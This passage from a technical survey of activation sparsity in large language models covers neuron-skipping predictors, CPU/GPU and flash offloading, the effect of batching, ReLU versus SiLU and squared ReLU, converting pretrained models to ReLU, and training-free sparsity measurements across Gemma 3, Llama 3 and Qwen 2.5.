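With Deja Vu's predictor, the model answered science questions as well as before but could hardly write a working program. A program is long, one wrong token can break it, and each error becomes part of the input for later tokens. Serbin and colleagues trained the predictors themselves, for a model that Deja Vu's designers never used, so the table may understate what the method can do. Still, the original evaluation had no tasks that required long answers, so it could not have revealed this kind of failure.

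### Later predictors

SVDP needs no training. In a ReGLU layer, a neuron is active only if gᵢ · x is positive, and one matrix W holds all the vectors gᵢ. Serbin and colleagues replace W with the product of two thin matrices, A and B, chosen so that ABx stays close to Wx on sample inputs. The system loads neuron i if

(ABx)ᵢ + bᵢ > 0

where bᵢ is an adjustable offset. With every offset at zero, the predictor missed many active neurons, and the model's average score over eight benchmarks fell from 38.9 to 31.0. With calibrated offsets it was 38.8.

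The calibration gives more weight to misses that change the output more. Missing a neuron with value n removes a vector of length |n|‖vᵢ‖ from the output, so the miss counts as an error of n²‖vᵢ‖². The procedure starts with offsets that catch nearly all active neurons. It then repeatedly adjusts one neuron's offset so that the predictor selects it less often, each time choosing the neuron whose adjustment adds the least error. It stops when the predictor skips the desired share of neurons.

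Serbin and colleagues also reduced the work wasted on false alarms. Their system first computes gᵢ · x for the selected neurons, then loads uᵢ and vᵢ only for those that turn out to be active. Suppose the predictor selects half of a layer's 11,008 neurons, and only a tenth of the layer is active. With vectors of length 4,096 and a predictor 256 units wide, the system needs about 35 million multiplications, compared with 135 million for the full layer. On a consumer GPU, the method made three models up to 1.8 times as fast and lowered average accuracy by less than a point.

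*ShadowLLM* (Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues, 2024) selects heads and neurons by their estimated effect on the loss instead of by activation size, as Deja Vu does, because a large activation may have little influence on the answer. To first order, setting an activation a to zero changes the loss L by −a · ∂L/∂a, so the absolute value of this product estimates the activation's importance. ShadowLLM uses this measure for attention heads and a similar one, based on the incoming weights, for neurons. The gradient is not available when the model is in use, so the predictor learns to estimate importance from examples. A single predictor after the first layer chooses which heads and neurons to compute in all later layers.

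| OPT-13B at 50% sparsity | Generation time | Average accuracy, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2,609 ms | 58.32% |
| Deja Vu-style predictors | 2,981 ms | 59.28% |
| ShadowLLM | 2,562 ms | 61.19% |

Akhauri and colleagues wrote their own Deja Vu-style predictors, which made this model 14% slower. A predictor in every layer adds little arithmetic, but the GPU has to start many more operations and load more data. ShadowLLM avoided most of that overhead but still reduced the running time by only 2%. Both methods scored higher than the full model, perhaps because the researchers trained the predictors on examples from the same seven tasks.

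### Hot and cold neurons

Deja Vu keeps the whole model in GPU memory, because any neuron might be needed for the next token. A personal computer often can't do this. OPT-30B takes up about 60 GB, while an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, has 24 GB.

PowerInfer uses the large differences in how often neurons fire. Song and colleagues recorded activity on about a million tokens of Wikipedia and found that 17% of the neurons in OPT-30B produced 80% of all activations. They call these neurons hot and the rest cold. The most active fifth of the neurons overlapped by more than 90% across different types of tasks, so one can identify the hot neurons in advance.

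The system stores hot neurons on the GPU and cold neurons in main memory, where the CPU processes them. A predictor determines which of their neurons the GPU and CPU compute. The GPU then adds the two results, which works because an MLP layer's output is a sum over neurons. For small batches, the CPU can compute its neurons in less time than it would take to copy their weights to the GPU.

On a PC with an RTX 4090, PowerInfer was on average 7.2 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally that assigns whole layers to the CPU or the GPU. The largest speedup was 11.69 times, for a ReLU version of Falcon-40B. There, skipping inactive neurons made the model 3.32 times as fast. Splitting each layer between the CPU and GPU raised this to 7.80 times, and placing neurons by firing frequency gave the rest, so much of the gain came from better use of the GPU.

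These results date from 2023 and depend on ReLU. The speedup was only 1.5 to 1.7 times for two SwiGLU models, and such models need other methods because their activations have no exact zeros. SVDP, which needs no training, has since matched PowerInfer's predictors in speed and slightly exceeded them in accuracy, though only with the whole model on the GPU.

Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple kept the weights in flash storage, which is larger than main memory but much slower. They ran OPT-6.7B on a laptop with room in main memory for about half of the model. Each row of the table adds one technique to those above it.

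| Technique | Data read from flash per token | Reading speed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload the whole model | 13.4 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half in main memory | 6.7 GB | 6.10 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Predict the active neurons | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Keep the neurons that recent tokens used | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
| Store each neuron's weights together | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

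Prediction reduced the data read to about a seventh of the original amount, but it reduced the time by only a third because flash storage reads small, scattered pieces slowly. Keeping recently used neurons in memory helped more, because nearby tokens reuse neurons, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had observed. Storing kᵢ and vᵢ side by side then doubled the size of each piece.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried storing each neuron with the one that most often fired alongside it. This failed because the same few very active neurons were paired with many others, so the system loaded them repeatedly. A more recent proposal, *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), would do the arithmetic inside the flash memory and avoid much of the data transfer.

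All such systems read different weights depending on the text, and Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) showed in *SparSEEty* that this can leak what users write.

### Many users at once

Companies that serve many users process requests in batches, so that the GPU loads each weight once for the whole batch. In a test by Lee and colleagues, increasing the batch from one sequence to 64 raised an A100's total output from 59 to 1,285 tokens per second, although each token took almost three times as long. A company would not give up a gain of that size for Deja Vu's twofold speedup, and combining the two is difficult because the GPU can skip only the neurons that are inactive for every sequence in the batch.

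If each token independently uses a share p of the neurons, a batch of B tokens uses a share 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ, by the same reasoning as for aggregated sparsity. For p = 5% and B = 32, this is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The table compares the formula with measurements on Llama-3.1-8B by Lee and colleagues, who used thresholds to skip about half of the weights for each token.

| Sequences in the batch | Formula, p = 5% | Formula, p = 52% | Measured share of weights, p = 52% |
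|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 10% | 77% | 75% |
| 4 | 19% | 95% | 92% |
| 8 | 34% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| 16 | 56% | almost 100% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 81% | almost 100% | not measured |

Real tokens overlapped slightly more than independent ones would, but with eight sequences there was almost nothing left to skip.

ReLU models can do better because their activity is sparser and less evenly spread. Suppose that a tenth of the neurons fire on 41% of tokens and the rest on 1%, which still averages 5%. A batch of 32 then uses nearly all of the first group and 28% of the second, or about 35% of the layer, compared with 81% if all neurons were equally active. Liu and colleagues found that the number of neurons in use grew more slowly than the batch, and took this as a sign of uneven activity. Slower growth alone is weak evidence, since it would also occur if all neurons were equally active.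 They suggested batching similar requests to increase the overlap, which is hard to do with live traffic.

The overlap also depends on the layer. In OPT-66B, Shrestha and colleagues found that the early layers, where each token activates under 1% of the neurons, stayed sparse in large batches, while the later layers used more of their neurons as the batch grew. In a simulated batch of 10,000 samples, the early layers of OPT models used nearly all their neurons, so the researchers concluded that these neurons are not dead. Voita and colleagues, however, found many dead neurons in these layers, and *Polar Sparsity* does not discuss the discrepancy. In versions of Llama 2 modified to be sparse, the advantage of sparsity disappeared quickly in all layers as the batch grew.

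Shrestha and colleagues relied mainly on skipping attention heads. Attention reads the KV cache, a store of vectors for all earlier tokens. Each sequence has its own cache, so batching does not reduce the data read per sequence, and the system can choose different heads for each sequence without also loading those chosen for the others. For OPT models, they also skipped MLP neurons, at a level suited to each layer, using GPU code written for batches. For Llama models, they left the MLP layers dense.

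With 30% of its attention heads in use, OPT-66B ran 1.66 times as fast as the full model on one sequence and 2.2 times as fast on 64. At large batch sizes, most of the speedup came from selecting attention heads. In one comparison with 64 sequences, selecting heads saved about 1.4 ms and selecting neurons about 0.2 ms, partly because the neuron predictor took four times as long to run. OPT-66B's average accuracy fell by one point. Llama 2 7B lost 1.4 points on average, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 41.8% to 35.6%.

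Later work also finds that skipping neurons helps mainly when serving a single user. Serbin and colleagues restrict their method to one sequence at a time and compute prompts in full, because the tokens in a prompt, like the sequences in a batch, activate different neurons, leaving few that can be skipped for all of them. *Vortex* (2026) aims to make sparsity compatible with batches by skipping weights in different units.

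Lee and colleagues calculated when skipping part of the KV cache saves more data reads than skipping weights. They compared skipping about half of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B with skipping 70% of the cache. For a single sequence, skipping weights saves more until the text reaches about 73,000 tokens. That threshold falls to about 19,000 tokens with two sequences, about 3,000 with four, and fewer than 300 with eight.

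## ReLU and SiLU models compared: how activation function, data and size set sparsity

Deja Vu and most of the systems that followed it work best with ReLU's exact zeros, which few current language models have. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used gated design and names Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, smooth functions became popular because models trained slightly faster with them and were slightly more accurate. PaLM and Llama adopted SiLU, while Falcon and MPT adopted GELU. The early comparisons behind this change used models with at most a few hundred million parameters and 35 billion tokens of text. In Shazeer's test, SwiGLU narrowly beat ReGLU.

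In return, developers gave up nearly all exact zeros, and methods that predict active neurons became less reliable. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *First Activations Matter*, applied a Deja Vu-style predictor to Llama 2 7B. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 13.95% to 7.22%.

To compare activation functions, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, using ReLU, GELU, SiLU and a function between GELU and ReLU. All the models performed about equally well, and functions closer to ReLU produced higher sparsity. GELU and SiLU sometimes performed slightly better, but the researchers argue that slightly longer training would let ReLU catch up. OPT has no gate, so this test doesn't cover the gated design that most developers now use.

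In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues compared ReLU and SiLU in gated models of several sizes. They first needed a measure of sparsity that allowed a fair comparison between the two functions.

### A measure that works without zeros

If only exact zeros count, every SiLU model looks dense, even if many of its neurons contribute almost nothing. Activations below a fixed threshold can be ignored instead, but a threshold that suits one layer may be too high or too low for another. The gate's activation is also a poor measure of a neuron's effect if the up-projection or the output vector vᵢ is small.

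Luo and colleagues therefore look at the whole vector that a neuron adds to the layer's output:

nᵢ = σ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

They skip every neuron for which the length of nᵢ is below a threshold ε, and measure the relative error this causes:

error = ‖Σ nᵢ over the skipped neurons‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Earlier work introduced this error measure and named it CETT, for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". All layers have the same permitted error, and a search finds the ε that produces that error in each layer.

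Here is an invented layer with five neurons and an output of length 5.

| Neuron | Vector nᵢ | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2.9, 0) | 2.9 |
| B | (0, 3.5) | 3.5 |
| C | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| D | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| E | (−0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| Layer output | (3, 4) | 5 |

| Threshold ε | Neurons skipped | Sum of skipped vectors | Relative error | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | D | (0, 0.1) | 2% | 20% |
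| 0.3 | D, E | (−0.2, 0.1) | 4.5% | 40% |
| 1 | C, D, E | (0.1, 0.5) | 10.2% | 60% |
| 3 | A, C, D, E | (3, 0.5) | 61% | 80% |

None of the five neurons outputs zero, but three of them together account for only a tenth of the output. The lengths of C, D and E add up to 0.8, but their vector sum has a length of only 0.51 because they point in different directions and partly cancel.

Luo and colleagues raise the permitted error until the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token, is 1% higher than with all neurons in use. The model's sparsity is the share of neurons skipped at that point.

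At any given sparsity, this method raised perplexity less than keeping a fixed number of neurons in each layer or using one threshold for the whole model. Averaged over ten models, the 1% rule lowered scores by 0.16 points on commonsense questions and 0.30 points on reading comprehension. A 5% rule lowered the reading scores by 2.21 points. The researchers acknowledge that the result still depends on the text used to measure perplexity.

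The measure also lowers the activation ratio of ReLU models, because it counts weak positive activations as inactive. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the ratio was 61% lower than when all nonzero outputs were counted as active. With the same reduction, a model with 8% of its neurons active by this measure would have about 20% with nonzero outputs. This matters when comparing *Sparsing Law* with the studies of T5 and OPT, which counted exact zeros.

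### More training data has opposite effects

Luo and colleagues trained models with 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 billion parameters, one with ReLU and one with SiLU at each size. They measured sparsity at many points during training and fitted a curve to each model's activation ratio A:

ReLU: A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α)

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c / D^α

D is the number of training tokens in billions, and A₀ is the ratio that the model approaches with unlimited data. The constants b, c and α differ from model to model. For the 0.8-billion-parameter models, the curves give these values:

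| Training tokens | Active neurons, ReLU | Active neurons, SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10.0% | 32.6% |
| 100 billion | 8.5% | 37.7% |
| 300 billion | 7.5% | 38.1% |
| Unlimited | 7.2% | 38.3% |

More data makes the ReLU model sparser and the SiLU model denser, so the gap between them widens. With unlimited data, the SiLU model would use about five times as many neurons per token as the ReLU model.

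The ReLU curve starts at 10.3% when D is zero, although about half the neurons in an untrained ReLU layer are active. Luo and colleagues excluded the warmup phase from the fit, so the curve describes the slow decline after the steep early fall that Li and colleagues saw in T5. This decline continues after the loss has almost stopped changing. Luo and colleagues suggest that neurons are still specialising at this stage and that developers could use sparsity to monitor this specialisation.

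It is unclear why SiLU models become denser. Ma and colleagues extend the gradient argument from Li and colleagues to SwiGLU and conclude that training pushes positive activations down less strongly than it does with ReLU. That would explain why a SiLU model is less sparse than a ReLU model, but not why its activation ratio rises.

The fitted curves are not as general as a law, because their constants vary widely between models. For ReLU, α ranges from 0.10 in the smallest model to 1.53 in a later 2.4-billion-parameter one, and c falls from 3.2 to 0.00016. A developer could fit the formula to the first part of a model's training to predict how sparse the model will become, but could not reuse a smaller model's constants.

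The ReLU and SiLU models performed about equally well. Averaged over the five sizes, the SiLU models scored 54.9% on commonsense questions and 41.6% on reading comprehension, while the ReLU models scored 54.6% and 42.2%. The models were too small to score above chance on programming, mathematics or broad tests of knowledge, so these results don't show which function is better on harder tasks.

Two other studies trained ReLU and SiLU models from scratch. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* compares them at 1.5 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens and describes the advantage of smooth functions as minor. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), models that switched randomly between SiLU and ReLU during training reached a lower training loss than models that used only ReLU. Some also outperformed ordinary ReLU models when both generated text with ReLU. Part of ReLU's disadvantage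 may therefore come from how it trains rather than from what a finished ReLU model can compute. At 90% sparsity, a 3-billion-parameter model from this study ran 1.65 times as fast on a CPU.

### Shape matters a little, size hardly at all

The limit A₀ changes little with the number of parameters.

| Parameters | Limit, ReLU | Limit, SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
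| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |

From the smallest to the largest model, the activation ratio rises by 1.7 points under ReLU and falls by 2.7 points under SiLU. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger T5 models were sparser. Luo and colleagues kept the proportions of their models similar, with a width-depth ratio (the length of the residual-stream vector divided by the number of layers) between 48 and 56. T5-Base's encoder has a width-depth ratio of 64.

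The researchers trained 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU models with nine different width-depth ratios. The limiting share of active neurons rose linearly with the ratio up to about 114, then fluctuated around 8%. Below that point, deeper and narrower models are therefore sparser. Very deep and narrow models trained unstably and had a clearly higher loss. Loss was lowest at ratios between 74 and 282, so the researchers recommend the lower end of that range for sparsity. They did not hold compute constant, and the deeper models took longer to train.

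Changing a model's shape can lower the activation ratio only slightly. The 0.1-billion-parameter model in the table has a limit of 6.1%, about two percentage points below the level that wide models reach, whereas replacing SiLU with ReLU lowers the ratio by more than 30 points.

Larger models approach their limits more slowly. After 100 billion tokens, the fitted ReLU curve is 0.6 points above its limit at 0.1 billion parameters and 1.4 points above it at 1.2 billion. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because neurons specialise, and a larger layer has many more ways to assign them to functions, such as handling a type of text. They infer that each function takes up a fixed share of a layer's neurons, because firing frequencies had a similar distribution at every size and most of 71,549 vocabulary tokens activated a similar share of neurons in small and large models. If a function takes up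 a fifth of the neurons, there are 45 ways to choose them in a layer of 10 but 4,845 ways in a layer of 20.

This counting argument is weak because training adjusts all the neurons together rather than trying assignments one by one, and many different assignments may work equally well. The similar firing patterns are better evidence, but they support the finding that size hardly affects the limit more than they support the explanation of speed.

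### The 2.4-billion-parameter model

Luo and colleagues then applied their findings to a larger model, using ReLU, a small width-depth ratio and nearly 800 billion training tokens. Extrapolated to unlimited data, the fitted curve approaches a limit of 6.48% active neurons, or 93.52% sparsity. At 800 billion tokens, the curve is already within 0.05 percentage points of that limit.

On one A800 data-centre GPU, the model generated 41.79 tokens per second with PowerInfer and 10.23 with llama.cpp, which computes every neuron. The researchers attribute this 4.1-fold speedup to sparsity, which can explain only part of it. In a model of this design, each MLP layer has three matrices of 2.5d² weights, where d is the length of the residual-stream vector, and attention has 4d² weights, so MLP layers hold 7.5 / 11.5, or about 65%, of the weights in each block. If generation time is proportional to the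 number of weights loaded, skipping 93.52% of the MLP weights reduces it to 35% + 65% × 6.48%, or about 39%, of the original, a speedup of about 2.6 times. The rest must come from other differences between the two programs.

### Converting finished models to ReLU

Retraining a large model from scratch to change its activation function takes a lot of compute, so Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the function in pretrained models with ReLU and continued training. They call this relufication and used 30 billion tokens for it, about 3% of the original training data for Llama 7B.

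| Model | Zeros before | Zeros after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B (GELU) | 1% | 94% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B (SiLU, gated) | 0% | 62% | 68.4% | 67.1% |

The models' average accuracy over nine tasks fell by 1.6 and 1.3 points, though ReLU may not account for all of the loss. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama scored 35.1% after continued training with SiLU and just under 35% after continued training with ReLU.

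Falcon became much sparser than Llama because of how the models were originally trained. The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during the short additional training. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, so one can predict the sparsity by counting how many pre-activations are already negative in the original model. To increase sparsity further, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried a shifted ReLU, max(0, z − b), which also sets small positive values to zero. They reported up to 90% sparsity.

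They also inserted ReLUs after the normalization layers, so that the inputs to attention and to the MLP layer's first projections contained zeros too. This reduced the arithmetic per token from 6.6 billion operations to 2.2 billion in Falcon and 2.9 billion in Llama. Average accuracy fell to 64.8% for Falcon and 66.4% for Llama.

Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, could not reproduce the high sparsity that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported for such changes. In their own experiments, neither plain nor shifted ReLU became sparser as training continued. They therefore added an L1 penalty on the activations, as Li and colleagues had done with ViT. The penalty starts small and grows in stages. At the end, they set the smallest positive activations to zero, which added about one point of sparsity.

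| Model | Original score (SiLU) | Score, ReLU only | Score, ProSparse | Sparsity, ReLU only | Sparsity, ProSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.96 | 37.62 | 38.46 | 66.98% | 89.32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.06 | 42.74 | 44.90 | 71.56% | 88.80% |
| MiniCPM-1B | 44.44 | not tested | 44.72 | not tested | 87.89% |

The scores are averages over seven groups of tasks. The "ReLU only" models are ReluLLaMA, earlier conversions of Llama 2 that anyone can download.

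The gradual increase mattered. When the researchers applied a constant penalty to Llama 2 7B, sparsity was similar at 88.62%, but the score fell to 36.34. The weight λ of the penalty in the last stage largely determines the final sparsity. In percent, it is approximately

sparsity = 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76 λ^0.30)

so raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 increases sparsity from about 79% to 86%.

Chenyang Song and colleagues conclude that their models perform as well as the originals, but the averages include losses on some tasks. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the programming score rose from 20.19 to 28.42 and school mathematics from 22.21 to 26.31, while commonsense reasoning fell from 72.58 to 69.76 and reading comprehension from 71.55 to 66.91. The additional training data included instruction-following examples, which the base models had not been trained on in this way and which may have caused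 the gains. A fairer test would give the SiLU model the same additional training.

ProSparse-7B generated 16.30 tokens per second with PowerInfer, while ReluLLaMA-7B generated 11.37 with the same program. Raising sparsity from 67% to 88% therefore made the model about 1.4 times as fast. The larger speedup of 4.52 times, for the 13-billion-parameter model, is again for PowerInfer relative to llama.cpp.

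Gated models are harder to make sparse because ReLU on the gate affects only one of the two factors. *Turbo Sparse* (2024) proposes applying ReLU to both, a function it calls dReLU:

activation = max(0, gᵢ · x) × max(0, uᵢ · x)

With dReLU, a neuron is active only if its gate and up-projection dot products are both positive. In the converted Llama 7B, the gate was positive for 38% of neurons. If the up-projection were positive half the time, independently of the gate, dReLU would reduce the share of active neurons to 19%.

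In *Turbo Sparse*, a dReLU model with 300 million parameters matched a SwiGLU model after 5 billion tokens of training. Its perplexity rose 2.6%, from 28.45 to 29.19, when the researchers kept only the largest activations at the highest sparsity they tested. Luo and colleagues allow an increase of only 1%. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) points out that such methods leave the rest of the model dense, so the model uses a much larger share of its total parameters than the 10% or less used in parts of the MLP layers.

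### Squared ReLU and the Nemotron models

Squared ReLU keeps ReLU's exact zeros but shrinks positive activations below 1 and enlarges those above 1, so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and 3 becomes 9. A few strong neurons then contribute a larger share of the output.

NVIDIA is the main user of squared ReLU among developers of open models. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists Nemotron-4 340B, Nemotron-H and Nemotron Nano 2 as models that use it, along with Modded-NanoGPT, a small model that volunteers compete to train quickly. The newer Nemotron 3 family also uses it.

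Zhu and colleagues measured the sparsity of Nemotron-H-8B, which has 24 MLP layers, 24 Mamba layers and 4 attention layers. They ran about a million tokens of web text through the model and counted exact zeros. On average, 92.73% of the activations were zero, which leaves about 1,560 of the 21,504 neurons in each layer active on a token. The average varied little between passages and never fell below 91.76%. Sparsity varied more between layers, from 86.5% to 97.2% among those the researchers list.

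Nemotron-H's sparsity is close to the 93.52% that Luo and colleagues report in *Sparsing Law*, but the two groups measured sparsity differently. Zhu and colleagues counted a neuron as active even if its output was tiny, so Luo's measure would probably give Nemotron-H a higher sparsity. Nobody had trained the model to be sparse. Zhu and colleagues also found that the sparsity of the 162-million-parameter Modded-NanoGPT rose from about 50% to 82% during training.

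BitSparse uses the zeros to save memory during training, when a model has to store its activations until it computes the gradients. Each activation normally takes 16 bits. BitSparse stores one bit to mark whether an activation is zero and the full 16 bits only if it isn't, which averages about 2.2 bits at Nemotron-H's sparsity. This reduced the memory needed for each additional token by only 30%, because much of the rest is used by other layers. The method loses no information, and it slowed training by no more than 1% at practical text lengths.

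Evidence on the quality of squared ReLU is mixed. Shvetsov and colleagues found that squaring the activation function improved their very small language model but lowered a vision transformer's accuracy by 7 to 10 points. In the largest comparison, *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) of NVIDIA trained mixture-of-experts models based on the company's Nemotron 3 with squared ReLU and with SwiGLU. The models had the same number of parameters and used a design that keeps weight and activation vectors at a fixed length.

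| Total parameters | Training tokens | Training loss, squared ReLU | Training loss, SwiGLU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.9946 | 1.9863 | 0.42% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.7573 | 1.7486 | 0.50% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.5772 | 1.5626 | 0.92% |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 1.4682 | 1.4537 | 0.99% |

SwiGLU did better at every size, and its lead grew with scale. Comparisons at around one billion parameters, such as those by Mirzadeh et al. and Luo et al., may therefore understate how much worse a large model performs without SwiGLU. At 30 billion parameters, the gap in loss on new text was 0.0097, or about 1% higher perplexity without SwiGLU. Luo et al. accept an increase of that size when they skip weak neurons.

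The test doesn't show how much of the gap is due to ReLU's zeros, because SwiGLU also has a separate gate and squared ReLU does not. In Shazeer's experiments, the gate accounted for most of the improvement. A comparison of SwiGLU with ReGLU or dReLU at 30 billion parameters would separate the two effects.

Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that SwiGLU's lower loss is worth 20–25% of the training cost, or 15–20% after allowing for its slower computation, and they recommend it for their design. Their estimate leaves out the savings from skipping inactive neurons when the trained model generates text. Those savings could be larger for a model that serves one person on a laptop, but in a data centre that processes many requests at once, few neurons are inactive for all of them.

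## Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5: sparsity without exact zeros

SwiGLU's lower loss is a reason to keep using models whose neurons almost never output exactly zero. Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many activations they could set to zero in such models, without retraining, before the models' answers got worse. They tested 13 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

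### The top-p rule and critical sparsity

Their top-p rule keeps the largest entries of a vector, by absolute value, until these hold at least a share p of the vector's total magnitude. It sets the rest to zero. Take two invented vectors of six numbers:

A = (0.5, −3, 0.2, 5, −0.3, 1)

B = (2, −1.5, 2, 1, −2, 1.5)

The absolute values add up to 10 in both.

| p | Kept in A | Sparsity of A | Kept in B | Sparsity of B |
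|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5, −3 | 67% | all but the 1 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 5, −3, 1 | 50% | all but the 1 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 5, −3, 1, 0.5 | 33% | all six | 0% |

A few entries hold most of A's magnitude, so the same p removes far more of A than of B.

Szatkowski and colleagues tested a range of values for p, using the same value in every layer, and recorded average sparsity and accuracy on nine tasks, mostly commonsense, science and general-knowledge questions. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy (69.3% for a model that normally scores 70%). Keeping a fixed number of entries gave nearly the same results as top-p. The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound because settings tuned to each layer might allow more sparsity.

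The top-p rule can be misleading when a vector contains a few enormous values, known as massive activations. These hold almost all of the magnitude, so the rule discards nearly everything else. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that this explains some very high sparsity readings in the gates of Gemma 3 27B.

### Four vectors in one layer

One could thin out four vectors in a gated MLP layer this way: the input x, the gate values σ(gᵢ · x), the up-projection values uᵢ · x, and the products of the last two, which form the intermediate vector. The researchers also thinned the input and intermediate vectors together, which they call "all inputs" because these two vectors feed the layer's three weight matrices.

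| Critical sparsity, pretrained models | Intermediate | All inputs | Gate | Input | Up-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2% | 35.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% | 40.5% | 28.5% | 34.6% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5% | 52.5% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1% | 66.3% | 53.0% | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4% | 30.9% | 26.5% | 28.1% | 28.8% |
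| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 39.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 46.5% | 36.7% | 17.2% | 42.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.5% | 41.0% | 25.9% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.2% | 50.4% | 39.6% | 39.4% | 43.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0% | 51.8% | 37.3% | 47.9% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.7% | 54.7% | 48.0% | 47.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65.7% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 54.1% | 52.5% |

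The intermediate vector tolerates the most sparsity in every model. Its entries are products, and a product is close to zero whenever either factor is. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, found that the inputs to Llama 3 8B's layers roughly follow a normal distribution, while the intermediate values follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. *Prox* calculates that, for idealised versions of these distributions, the largest 30% of entries hold 88% of the sum of squares under the Laplace and 78% under the normal.

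The gate tolerates less sparsity than the plain input in ten of the 13 models, which is surprising because its activation function shrinks negative values towards zero. A neuron with a small gate value can still be important if its up-projection value is large. For example, 0.1 × 8 is larger than 0.5 × 0.2.

### Why the sparsest vector is the hardest to exploit

A system has to compute the entries of the intermediate vector to find out which ones are small. This uses all of the gate and up-projection matrices, which hold two-thirds of the layer's weights, so the system can only skip weights in the down-projection. The table converts critical sparsity into the share of the layer's weights that each approach could avoid using, given three matrices of equal size.

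| Basis for skipping | Matrices partly skipped | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate vector, computed in full | Down | 25% | 17% |
| Up-projection | Gate, down | 28% | 20% |
| Gate | Up, down | 35% | 19% |
| Input | Gate, up | 34% | 25% |
| All inputs | All three | about 66% | about 39% |
| Intermediate vector, known in advance | All three | 74% | 52% |

The all-inputs row is approximate because its critical sparsity averages two vectors. Sparsity in the intermediate vector would save the most if a system knew the vector in advance, but it saves the least if the system has to compute the vector first. Learned predictors like Deja Vu's try to predict it, but they need training and sometimes miss important neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore consider sparsifying the inputs the most practical training-free approach.

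Dropping one entry of x removes one term from each neuron's dot products, but all the neurons still take part in the computation, so input sparsity does not mean that few neurons are active.

### Tasks, training and other kinds of model

Critical sparsity varied considerably between tasks. It tended to be higher on tasks that were easier for the model, though there were many exceptions. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that thresholds set on one dataset may not suit another. *Prox* reports that thresholds set on general instruction text gave an average sparsity within 1.7 points of the target on five other datasets, which suggests that the amount of computation is fairly predictable across datasets. But the right sparsity can still differ between tasks.

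Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the intermediate vector's critical sparsity from 74.1% to 84.1% in Gemma 3 27B and from 51.9% to 62.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered critical sparsity in four of the six Qwen 2.5 models, including a drop from 71.2% to 59.8% in the 3-billion-parameter model. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences as consistent across architectures, but their Qwen figures do not support this.

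They also compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which reasons at length before answering. Sparsity hurt the reasoning version slightly less on school mathematics, and moderate sparsity improved its score on a test of truthfulness. But its score on a broad knowledge test fell faster than the other version's, because sparsity lengthened its outputs until they hit the researchers' length limit. Longer outputs would also offset part of any gain in speed.

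In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 8 of 128 experts per token, the experts tolerated at least as much activation sparsity as ordinary MLP layers. The average level they tolerated also changed little from task to task, unlike that of the dense models.

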